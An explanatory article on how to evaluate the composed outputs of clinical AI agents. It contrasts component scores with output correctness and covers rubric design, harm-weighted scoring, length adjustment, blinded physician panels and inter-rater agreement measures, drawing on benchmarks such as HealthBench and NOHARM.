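# Judging the Whole Output of a Clinical AI Agent

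## What an agent's output is, and what component scores leave out

A clinical AI agent is a computer system, built around a large language model, that works through several steps on a medical task before it answers or acts. It can query a patient's record, search the literature, run a calculator or an image-analysis program, and use the results to choose its next step. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties: intermediate results that influence later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory of the task that carries over between steps, or several modules with divided responsibilities. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers one medical question in one turn.

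The agent's final product is its composed output, which may be a summary, a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation or a set of orders. The clinician reads this output and seldom sees the trajectory, the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls and results behind it. Steps are much easier to score than the output, because an evaluator can tell from a log whether a database query ran but not whether the advice was good.

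### From request to report

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how one cancer agent works. The agent received a one-page history of a fictional patient and a request with several parts. Its language model, GPT-4, drew up a plan and chose tools. It could call MedSAM, which outlines tumours on scans; models that predict mutations from tissue slides; a calculator; web and PubMed search; and OncoKB, a database that links cancer mutations to drugs. It could also use one tool's result as input to another. In one case, the agent had MedSAM outline a tumour on two scans from different dates, passed both areas to the calculator, and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14.

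The agent then split the request into up to 12 narrower questions and pulled passages for each from a library of about 6,800 medical documents. Finally, it wrote a plan for the answer and then the answer, with citations.

The recommendation in that last step combines a guideline passage that doesn't mention the patient with a scan that doesn't mention a drug. This is the synthesis, the part of the output that draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence that none of them contains alone. Xu and colleagues give an example from clinical notes. A family doctor records forgetfulness, a neurologist records five years later that the patient has been getting lost, and a psychiatrist records apathy three years after that. Each note is unremarkable by itself, but an agent that reads all three may raise the possibility of dementia. A grader can't check that suggestion by looking it up in any one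 note.

### Six questions that are easily confused

A component measure is a score for one step of the agent's run. Two common ones are tool-call success, the share of required calls that the agent made and that ran without error, and retrieval accuracy, how reliably the search returns passages relevant to the question. Readers often take a high score on either as evidence that the output is good, which treats six separate questions as one.

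| Question | What it takes to answer it | Do tool-call success and retrieval accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tools run? | The log of the run | Yes, tool-call success does |
| Does each cited source exist? | Looking up every reference | In part: a retrieved document exists, but the agent may cite something else |
| Does the source support the claim? | Reading the source beside the claim | No |
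| Is the conclusion correct? | A confirmed diagnosis, or the judgment of experts | No |
| Does it suit this patient? | Knowledge of the patient's other illnesses, drugs, wishes and circumstances | No |
| Does it help the user? | Watching what clinicians or patients do with it | No |

Even the first row shows less than it seems to, because a tool can run and still return a wrong result. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 narrative review, describes AgentMD, a system that extracts risk calculators from published papers and applies them to patients. Its computing logic was correct 87.6% of the time, so some of its calculators would run smoothly but apply a faulty formula. An agent can also give a wrong answer when the tool is sound. The same review reports an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators reduced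 the share of wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents. The remaining errors presumably come from what the agent fed into the calculator or how it read the result.

Retrieval has a similar problem because these search systems rank passages by similarity of meaning. Ferber and colleagues point out that the question "Which drug is approved for NSCLC?" (NSCLC is a type of lung cancer) closely resembles a guideline sentence stating that drug A is *not* approved for it. They added a second ranking step to rank such passages lower.

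### A constructed case: the kidney dose

Suppose an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg is in hospital with a blood clot in her lung. Her doctor asks an agent for a summary of her case and a dose of enoxaparin, an injected drug that prevents clotting. The usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours. If her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL per minute, the dose falls to 1 mg per kilogram once a day.

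The agent searches the record, finds a blood creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL, and sends it to a calculator that applies the Cockcroft–Gault formula for women:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine) = (60 × 60 × 0.85) ÷ (72 × 0.8) ≈ 53 mL per minute

That blood test is seven months old. This morning's creatinine was 1.8 mg/dL, which puts her clearance at about 24. The report lists 53 as her current kidney function and recommends 60 mg twice a day. That is double the daily amount she should have, and the drug's main danger is bleeding.

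Every tool call succeeded. The record search returned a genuine result, and the calculator did its sum correctly. Suppose the report makes 40 atomic claims, the smallest statements a reader can check individually, and 39 are right, giving a claim accuracy of 97.5%. The one wrong claim is a decisive error, meaning it changes what the clinician or patient would do.

Claim accuracy is an average that gives her kidney function the same weight as the year of her hip operation. If a hundred reports each contained one such error, claim accuracy would still be 97.5%, but all hundred doses would be wrong. If a competing system's report had four errors in the family history, it would score 90% but get the dose right, so anyone who chose between the two systems on claim accuracy would choose the dangerous one.

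The source exists, since the old blood test is in the record. A reader who checks only that the number matches will accept the claim, and noticing the error requires comparing the test's date with the word "current". The agent's trajectory would also have shown that the test was old, although evaluators disagree about whether to grade an agent's path or only its result.

Correcting the clearance would fix the conclusion but leave the last two questions open. If the woman lives alone and has a tremor, a daily injection at home may not suit her, even at the right dose for her kidneys. And even a correct, suitable recommendation is no use if it arrives after the doctor has written the prescription.

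### Real scores that come apart

Ferber and colleagues tested their agent on 20 fictional cases, mostly cancers of the digestive system, and scored several of these things separately. Four clinicians with oncology expertise graded the answers independently. Their majority vote set the final grade, and ties went to the worse grade.

| What the clinicians counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Required tool calls that the agent made and that ran | 56 of 64 | 87.5% |
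| Statements that were correct | 223 of 245 | 91.0% |
| Citations that matched the statement | 194 of 257 | 75.5% |
| Expected treatments and tests that the answers included | 95 of 109 | 87.2% |
| Sub-questions that the agent answered | 63 of 67 | 94.0% |

The figure in the first row depends heavily on which calls are counted. None of the required calls the agent made failed, and the shortfall consists of eight it never made. A developer who counted only the required calls attempted could have reported 100%. A successful call also did not guarantee a good result. The team had no expert-drawn outlines to check MedSAM's against, and the model that read scans left out findings and made mistakes in some of its reports.

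Citations did worst. Of the 63 that failed, 59 were irrelevant to the statement and four contradicted it, even though the agent compared its draft with the retrieved passages before finishing. Only 22 statements were wrong, so unless the bad citations were concentrated in those 22, many true statements cited a source that did not support them. A citation audit and a test of correctness therefore catch different faults.

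The abstract describes 91.0% as the share of *cases* in which the agent reached correct clinical conclusions, but it is the share of correct *statements*, which are segments of an answer that end at a citation or a change of topic. The clinicians judged 16 of the 22 failed statements incorrect and six potentially harmful, a label for advice such as a contraindicated treatment. A case had about 12 statements on average. If the errors fell at random, only about a third of the cases would have been free of them (0.91¹² ≈ 0.32), but most would have been if the errors clustered in two or three cases. The overall figure is compatible with either, and a doctor deciding whether to rely on the agent would want to know which it was.

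Component scores are still useful. GPT-4 supplied 87.2% of the expected items with tools and 30.3% without them, so the tools clearly mattered. When the team tried two other models in the same role, Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required calls and Mixtral 8x7B completed 7.8%, and the team dropped both. It makes sense to reject systems with very low tool scores and then examine the output of those that score high.

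The percentages are out of date. The agent ran once per case on a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and today's models are far stronger. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026), a review, treats the study as a demonstration of technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness. According to another review, *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), researchers still test agents for cancer care and treatment planning largely on simulated or past cases. Evaluations of newer systems still need to count these things separately, since a better model may improve them at different rates.

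### What one developer could and could not check

Sapir, a physician and research scientist, ran into the same divide while building a health agent. Sapir's January 2026 account, *how we actually evaluate agents (health)*, describes a "metabolic health report" that the agent composed from diet logs and readings from a wearable continuous glucose monitor. The team kept the inputs and the task fixed to see whether changes to the system improved the report.

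Sapir separates form from essence. Automatic tests could check form, meaning whether a citation existed, whether the agent had called the tool, and whether the numbers in the report traced back to tool outputs. Essence was hard to test automatically. It included clinical appropriateness, narrative coherence (whether the report made sense as a whole or only listed metrics), and usefulness to the patient or clinician.

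The failures that Sapir found by reading outputs by hand show why. Some reports applied the 54 mg/dL threshold for low blood sugar, which comes from diabetes guidelines, to people without diabetes. Others labeled probable sensor errors in healthy people "SEVERE HYPOGLYCEMIA". Reports also drew conclusions about insulin sensitivity that the glucose data could not support, or made claims about meals without any diet data. In the threshold example, the glucose reading and the threshold could both be fully traceable, even though the threshold was the wrong one for that person.

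The team wrote a new test for each failure it found, then changed the system until it passed. This slightly expands what routine checks can catch, but someone with clinical knowledge has to notice each mistake first, and Sapir concludes that expert opinion is "non-negotiable". Asking users is not a substitute. Sapir cites research at Google in which ordinary users were poor at telling a good health report from a bad one, while experts could do so easily and largely agreed. Sapir's account covers one team's experience with a prototype and gives no error counts, so it shows what kinds of failure form checks miss but not how common they are.

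### What the CHAI framework measures

In July 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, AI developers and researchers, released version 1.0 of a framework for testing healthcare agents. One difficulty its working group kept returning to was how to evaluate these agents when "no accepted gold standard for agent evaluation exists" (CHAI, 2026).

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* defines each metric separately. Several concern tools. Tool selection accuracy measures how well the agent picks the right tool from a list that includes decoys. Tool invocation correctness compares the structure of the agent's function call with that of a correct call. Tool execution success rate measures whether the required tools ran, and the study that CHAI cites for it used financial tools. Goal completion rate counts a task as a success only if the final result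 matches a target that experts or an answer key set in advance, and the agent did nothing unsafe or unauthorised on the way. The framework also includes errors of omission and users' overreliance on the agent, but gives no benchmark value for either.

CHAI also sorted the metrics into a grid by type of agent action, and they are unevenly spread. Tool calling has 17 metrics, and computer use has 11, including success on multi-step clinical tasks in a simulated record system. Another 15, including goal completion, apply to every type of action. Data interaction, which covers how agents access and interpret health data, has no metrics of its own, nor does context and hand-off, which covers how agents arrange information for people and other agents. Task execution, the category for real workflows and deliverables, has six, but only two deal with composed text: the share of required claims that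 a summary contains, and how much a doctor must edit a draft. CHAI marks 32 gaps in all, including missing metrics for how often data is omitted and how often context drops out without warning.

The kidney error belongs under data interaction, because the agent had access to the right record but misread which result was current. CHAI has no metric for that category yet, and it deserves credit for marking the gap. The wider literature also leans towards technical metrics. A review that CHAI cites found them in 83% of studies of agents, human-centred metrics in 30%, and both in 15%. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an analysis of agentic AI in healthcare, calls this tendency an "evaluation blind spot".

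### What "clinical-grade" means

Companies nevertheless sell agents and chatbots as "clinical-grade", a term that sounds like a test result. In October 2025, Lyra Health (2025) announced what it called the first "clinical-grade" AI experience for mental health care. The company did not define the term and did not respond when Robert Hart of The Verge asked for a definition. George Horvath, a physician and law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told The Verge that "clinical-grade AI" has no specific regulatory meaning.

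Nothing from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contradicts Horvath. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource without legal force, has no entry for the term. But the agency's January 2026 guidance on wellness products lists claims of "medical- or clinical-grade" quality among those that can take a product out of the lightly regulated wellness category, according to *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. In July 2025, the FDA had sent the wearable maker WHOOP a warning letter that cited the company's promise of "medical grade" insights alongside its daily blood pressure estimates, the National Law Review reported. So these words can bring a product under medical-device rules without specifying how well it must perform.

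The phrase can be tested only once someone specifies a use and a threshold. CHAI describes its benchmark values as reference points from the literature, not pass marks, and tells organisations to set their own thresholds based on local conditions. An agent that drafts a summary for a doctor to check against the chart may be good enough even with an error rate that would be intolerable in one that sets the enoxaparin dose.

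## Writing the criteria an output is graded against

A grader can mark the enoxaparin report down for its wrong dose only if the rubric, a written and often weighted list of criteria, covers the dose. Rubric writers settle much of the score before any agent runs, because they decide who the output is for, what to compare it with, what it must and must not contain, how much each failure matters and how the marks combine.

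### The task, the user and the comparator

Answers for doctors and answers for patients need different rubrics. A doctor who asks for an enoxaparin dose needs the number, the kidney result it is based on and a plan for blood tests. The patient needs to know how to inject the drug and which signs of bleeding mean she should return to hospital. OpenAI's first health benchmark, HealthBench, mixes conversations with laypeople and with health workers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. In April 2026 the company added HealthBench Professional, which covers only clinicians' uses.

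A vague task also makes it hard to say what counts as an omission. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on the kind of questions primary care doctors send to specialists. Many of the omissions they counted were missing patient advice or follow-up plans. They concede that a model or a doctor may not see these as part of the job, even when the instructions ask for them.

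The comparator is whatever the output has to match or beat. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) graded machine-written second opinions on difficult hospital cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used the published diagnosis as the answer key for diagnosis, but not as a complete guide to treatment, where several plans may be acceptable.

Other evaluators compare models with doctors. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated those answers below the ones from GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model that OpenAI offers free. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. OpenAI made the same point about a similar result in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models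 outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Wu and colleagues also used the harm that could follow if the doctor did nothing as a comparator, which most benchmarks lack.

### Overall marks, fixed headings and case-by-case lists

The simplest criterion is a global rating, a single mark for the whole output. It is quick, and it lets an expert weigh things nobody thought to list. But the mark doesn't show what went wrong, and two graders can mean different things by the same number.

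Graders can score every case on the same fixed dimensions. Bokov and colleagues use eight, each scored from 0 (not met) to 3 (fully met): factual grounding, ranking of the patient's problems, use of the data, coherence of reasoning, differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the illness), final conclusion, management and safety. Physicians also gave a separate overall rating. Scores on each dimension can show where two systems differ. Reports written to a structured template averaged 2.740 on management, against 2.436 for free-form reports, the template's clearest advantage on any criterion.

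A heading such as "management" still leaves the grader to notice that a dose is wrong, whereas criteria written for one case can name the dose. In *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They had GPT-4.1 score both answers in pairs that differed only in one critical clinical fact. They also checked how many of the physicians' criteria for the same questions each rubric covered.

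| Rubric given to the judge | Correct answer scored higher | Tie | Physicians' criteria covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | – |
| Generic headings | 27.8% | 70.4% | 4.2% |
| List for the case, written by GPT-4o from the question alone | 30.4% | 68.6% | 40.8% |
| List for the case, built from retrieved medical sources | 38.2% | 61.8% | 50.2% |

The best lists of criteria doubled the judge's success rate, but the judge still failed to tell the right answer from the wrong one in about six pairs out of ten. Those lists also missed half of what physicians thought worth checking. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote them, and a current one would probably do better. Even so, a developer who generates a rubric automatically should have a clinician read it for gaps.

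### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench, released in May 2025, grades each conversation against its own list of criteria. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to assemble 5,000 realistic conversations, The Decoder reported. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation. A physician-written criterion may require the model to include a particular fact or avoid jargon. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, and some deduct points for misleading advice, according to TechRound.

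GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the most the answer could have earned (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Penalties are subtracted from the points earned, so an answer that could earn 40 points, earns 36 and loses 10 for a dangerous instruction still scores 65%.

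OpenAI also reports a subset called HealthBench Consensus, limited to criteria that at least two physicians validated. In its June 2026 account, OpenAI says physicians also wrote the rubrics for HealthBench Professional, but it doesn't say who settled disagreements among them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports that the model scored 51.4 out of 100 on HealthBench, 94.7 on the Consensus subset and 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, after an adjustment for answer length. The system around a model also matters. According to Optometry Times (2026), OpenAI reported in April that GPT-5.4 did better on HealthBench Professional inside its ChatGPT for Clinicians product than on its own, and that it beat physician-written answers in that product.

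Scores from different dates are hard to compare. OpenAI had earlier reported a HealthBench score of 67.2 for GPT-5's thinking version, but without a length adjustment and on an older implementation of the test. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also corrected its HealthBench figures because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anyone who quotes a score should give the test version and date.

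### OpenBioRQ's frozen checklist

A rubric can work even when nobody knows the right answer. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions and had agents attempt them with literature and database tools. The benchmark tests how well agents help with research, not patient care, but its grading checklist suits any synthesis that needs to convey uncertainty.

For each question, a strong language model drafts five to eight criteria of four types:

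- *must mention*: a key fact, mechanism or method
- *must acknowledge*: an uncertainty or gap in the evidence
- *must ground*: a claim that needs real cited evidence behind it
- *must avoid*: a forbidden behaviour, such as presenting an open question as settled

Jeong then freezes the list, so that every judge grades every answer against the same items. Each criterion has a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3. The judge gives it a value *v* of 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. For *must avoid*, 1 means that the answer stayed clear of the behaviour. The score is the weighted average:

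score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

One question asks whether therapies aimed at the glymphatic system, the brain's waste-clearance network, can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The answer must mention the target AQP4 polarization, acknowledge that no such therapy has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and not claim that one is proven. Suppose these criteria carry weights of 2, 3 and 3. An answer that names the target, only hints at the lack of trials (for half credit) and makes no false claim scores (2 + 1.5 + 3) ÷ 8 = 0.81. A blank page scores 3 ÷ 8 = 0.38 because it makes no false claim. Jeong counts a question as solved at a score of 0.5.

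Before adopting the checklist, Jeong had language models score answers on broad dimensions. The rank correlation between different LLM judges, which is 1 when they put answers in the same order, was 0.35 with the broad dimensions and 0.82 with the frozen checklist. This is good evidence that concrete criteria make grading more repeatable, but judges would also agree more if they shared a flawed list, so it doesn't show that the criteria are right. Jeong left testing agreement with human experts for later work.

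### Weighting by harm: NOHARM

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark to score what an answer leaves out as well as what it wrongly recommends. They drew 100 cases from consultations at Stanford Health Care, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details so nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that shouldn't affect the advice. The originals and variants make 1,100 tasks.

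To write the rubrics, the team asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 possible actions. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | Error, and how severe |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | The doctor should do this | Omission if the answer leaves it out: mild, moderate, severe |
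| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Commission if the answer recommends it: mild, moderate, severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters classified it as severe. One case concerns a woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs, which the study presents as the weaker answer.

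The main score, a weighted F1, balances precision (how much of the answer's advice that matches the list is appropriate) against recall (how much of the appropriate care the answer includes). Mild, moderate and severe errors count in the ratio 1:8:24. The team chose this ratio because it kept the ranking of models stable, so it doesn't mean a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

In tests of 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's advice.

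These rates describe what could happen if a clinician followed the answer as a complete plan, not how many patients were injured. The automated grader was strict and often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, which probably inflates the omission figure.

*IatroBench* (2026), a second benchmark that scores the two kinds of harm separately, also found more omission harm than commission harm. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while average commission harm stayed below 0.5 for four of them and reached 0.61 for the worst. A version of Claude Opus graded the outputs. Opus was also one of the six models and got the lowest omission harm score, so its rank is less trustworthy than the overall pattern. A rubric that mainly lists things an output must not say would miss most of the harm that both benchmarks found.

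### How an average hides a decisive error

Suppose clinicians write ten criteria for the report on the 80-year-old woman with a clot in her lung. Failing any of the first three could cause severe harm: the report must use this morning's kidney result, recommend 60 mg once a day and avoid adding a second anticoagulant. Failing any of the next four carries a moderate risk: the report must say how doctors confirmed the clot, list her other drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, plan repeat blood tests and name the warning signs of a bleed. The last three are minor and require the report to include her past operations, her family history and a citation for the dosing rule.

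Report A uses the old kidney result and doubles the daily dose, but meets the other eight criteria. Report B gets the kidney function and the dose right, but leaves out the warning signs and all three minor items.

| How the marks combine | Report A (wrong dose) | Report B (right dose) |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion counts equally | 80% | 60% |
| Severe, moderate and mild count 3, 2 and 1 | 70% | 75% |
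| Severe, moderate and mild count 24, 8 and 1 | 55% | 90% |
| As above, capped at 25% after any severe failure | 25% | 90% |

With equal weights, the dangerous report scores higher, just as it did on claim accuracy. Weighting the criteria by harm ranks the two reports correctly, but has less effect as the list grows. Adding 20 moderate criteria that Report A meets would raise its score in the third row from 55% to 82% with the dose still wrong, but its capped score would stay at 25%.

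A must-pass criterion is stricter still, because a report that fails it fails outright. CHAI's goal completion rate applies this rule to unsafe actions. But one badly worded criterion or one careless grader can then fail a good report, so must-pass lists should be short, and a second clinician should confirm each failure.

Bokov and colleagues cap the scores on individual criteria when a report contains an invented fact that matters clinically, such as a test result that appears nowhere in the source documents. The report scores 0 for factual grounding. Any differential diagnosis, conclusion or management plan that rests on the invented fact scores at most 1 out of 3, however fluent the reasoning.

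The cap has two gaps. The study averages the eight criteria without weights, so a report that scored 0 for grounding, 1 for each of the three dependent criteria and 3 for each of the other four would still average 1.9 out of 3. The rule also applies only to invented content, so it wouldn't cover the old creatinine result in Report A, which was genuine. Capping the total score for any decisive error, whatever its cause, would close both gaps.

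Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, set a threshold on the number of criteria met. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese-language cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria written by clinicians. If an answer meets *s* criteria and the threshold is *k*, its score is:

100 × max(0, s − k + 1) ÷ (30 − k + 1)

The benchmark score is the average over all cases. The team set *k* at 7, the average number of criteria that attending physicians met when they answered 250 of the cases. An answer that meets six criteria scores 0, one that meets seven scores 4.2, and an answer must meet all 30 to score 100. The best of the 15 models, ERNIE-5.0, scored 38.20, which is what a model would score if it met about 15 criteria in every case.

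This denies credit to very thin answers, but an answer with a decisive error can still score high. All 30 criteria count the same, so an answer could get the dose wrong, meet the other 29 and score 96. The metric, whose full name is the Clinically Applicable Consistency Score, also does a poor job of rewarding consistency. A model that meets seven criteria in every case scores 4.2, while one that alternates between 14 and none scores 16.7, though both average seven.

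### Long answers and blind spots

The physicians in that calibration exercise met only seven of the 30 criteria, although clinical experts had checked the lists. Zheng and colleagues explain that doctors write down the most urgent points from their own specialty and don't try to cover everything. The models met more criteria, at least partly because they wrote more. A long list of criteria rewards thoroughness, but it can also reward padding, because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion.

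OpenAI acknowledges this problem and now adjusts for it. It ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and estimated how much the score rose with length. The adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. It subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional for each additional 500 characters, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

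Adjusting for length can remove an apparent lead. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 before adjustment with answers averaging 2,208 characters, while GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 with answers averaging 1,724. After adjustment, both scored 49.6. Length mattered much less in NOHARM, where a penalty for answers longer than the experts' longest reference left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

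A flat penalty per character lowers the score at the same rate for a necessary warning as for a redundant paragraph. OpenAI also fitted its length adjustment to chat answers, and an agent's report may be far longer. At the HealthBench Professional rate, a 10,000-character report would lose 23.5 points, however useful it was. For long reports, it makes more sense to set a length limit in the task or to deduct points directly for irrelevant material.

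Rubrics also cover only what their authors foresaw, and adjusting for length doesn't fix that. A response gets no credit for a sound but unusual recommendation that isn't on the list, and it loses no points for an unexpected mistake. Authors working alone miss a lot. Specialists who reviewed the consultation cases for NOHARM adjusted the original recommendations or filled in missing case details in 61% of cases, often by adding a test or an acceptable alternative.

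Wu and colleagues countered this by collecting options from eight models and assigning case reviews to specialists from different institutions. They also kept 70% of the cases private so that developers couldn't train a model on the answers. Even so, most of their raters came from academic medical centres, whose practices may differ from those of a rural clinic.

It also matters whether the people who write the rubrics are independent of the developer. OpenAI says it uses feedback from its network of more than 260 physicians both to inform how ChatGPT answers health questions and to create the rubrics that measure those answers. Some of the improvement in its scores could therefore come from models learning this group's preferences. Rubrics written by clinicians who had no part in building the product would help show whether this is happening.

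Even independent authors can't list every possible mistake, so a rubric can include one open criterion, "any other error that could seriously harm this patient", with the same cap as a wrong dose. This works only if the grader knows enough medicine to recognise such an error.

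## Having clinicians grade the output

Most evaluations of composed clinical text rely on doctors' medical knowledge. But doctors disagree with one another, and a poorly designed panel can produce precise-looking scores that mean very little.

### Running a blinded panel

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, followed most of the steps that a fair comparison needs. They selected 60 of the 349 outpatient cases they had collected from 62 hospitals. Sixteen language models each wrote a report on every case. Sixty practising physicians each wrote up six cases close to their own specialty, which gave every case six human reports. Models and physicians received the same example of the required format. The team then removed the names from all 1,320 reports and shuffled them. Five senior specialists who hadn't written any of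 the reports scored them from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions.

The weakest step was the choice of cases. The full set included 29 patients with muscle, bone or pain problems and 27 with neurological, psychiatric or sleep problems, but none of them appeared among the 60. Thyroid disease made up 3% of the full set but 15% of the 60. A random sample, or one drawn in fixed proportions from each type of case, would have avoided this.

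The mix of cases can change a result considerably. In *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, Long, Wang and Yang (2026) tested an agent on 74 past cases of hip disease. It reached the right diagnosis in 85.1% of them, but in only 6 of the 13 that experts had labelled complex. With equal numbers of easy, moderate and complex cases, its accuracy would have been about 78%. Evaluators can include extra hard cases, as long as they report each level of difficulty separately.

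Human-written reports give the scores a reference point, since an average of 4.1 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing how doctors score. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.667 points above the physicians and beat their mean score in 58 of 60 cases. Yet most of the leading models prescribed more ingredients and higher total doses than the physicians did, and some prescriptions included products from protected animals, such as pangolin scales. Xie and colleagues concluded that high blinded scores did not necessarily mean a model's advice matched real practice.

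Blinding matters because graders' beliefs about who wrote a text affect their ratings. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which readers rated replies higher when they believed a physician had written them, even if an AI had. Removing names may not be enough to hide the source. Xie and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often added explanations in brackets and that Gemini sometimes left English phrases in Chinese reports, while physicians wrote more concisely. Specialists who read hundreds of these reports could have learned to recognize the AI-written ones. Evaluators can test for this by asking graders to guess the source of each report after scoring it, and the blinding failed if the guesses are much better than chance.

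Grading outputs in random order keeps fatigue from always affecting the same system. It also helps if graders write down their own answer before they see the output, as the physicians in the hip study did, because otherwise a fluent report can lead them to its conclusion.

Graders also need a way to say that they don't know. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked language models' short answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

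All ten physicians graded the five answers to each of 200 shared questions. For the other 3,600 questions, two physicians graded each answer, and the tenth physician voted when those two produced no majority. This happened for 2,770 of the 18,000 answers, and the tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of those cases.

A deciding vote produces a label but doesn't show which grader was right. When graders disagree about a possible decisive error, such as a doubled dose, they should discuss it with the patient's record open. Evaluators should still keep the original scores and calculate agreement from those, since graders will agree once they have negotiated a common answer.

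### Scores or preferences

Graders can score each output on a scale or say which of two outputs they prefer. Stating a preference is quick and picks up small differences. It also avoids the problem of one doctor giving a 3 where another would give a 4. However, a preference doesn't show whether either output is good enough to use. If two reports both give twice the correct enoxaparin dose, the graders will choose the better-written one.

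*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods. Four physicians read health summaries of 31 real people, whose profiles came from Google's earlier Personal Health Agent study. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three summaries of each person. One used only demographic details and daily wearable readings. Another also used health predictions from a new model trained on wearable data, and the third used the person's actual results, where available, instead of the predictions. The physicians saw all three side by side and scored them from 1 to 5 on one criterion before moving to the next, giving 1,860 ratings in total.

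Summaries written with the predictions or the actual results scored significantly higher than those written without either. The first two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.396), and the team describes them as comparable. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good. To show that, evaluators need to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test whether the real difference is smaller.

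When graders score outputs side by side, their scores are also partly relative. The same mediocre summary may get a 4 beside two poor ones and a 3 beside two excellent ones. An evaluator who needs to know whether an output meets a fixed standard should have graders score it alone first and compare it with others afterwards.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that two graders mark the same way. It can look high when one mark is much more common than the other. Suppose two doctors each check 100 reports for dangerous errors, and each flags 10, but only 5 of the flagged reports are the same. They agree on 5 dangerous reports and 85 safe ones, so their agreement is 90%, even though each doctor missed half of the reports the other flagged.

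Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each doctor had flagged 10 reports at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Philipp and colleagues' results show the same effect in real grades. Raw agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 80.1% to 89.1%, depending on which model had written the answers, while kappa averaged 0.61. The two measures can even point in opposite directions:

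| Model that wrote the answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.1% | 0.618 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9% | 0.656 |

The smaller model got 13.6% of the core answers right. Two graders who marked that share correct at random would agree about 76% of the time. The larger model got about 43% right across the whole benchmark, which puts chance agreement near 51%, so the physicians' 82.9% agreement was more impressive. Agreeing was also easy because each answer was a word or a short term and the graders could see a reference answer. A panel that grades long reports will probably agree less.

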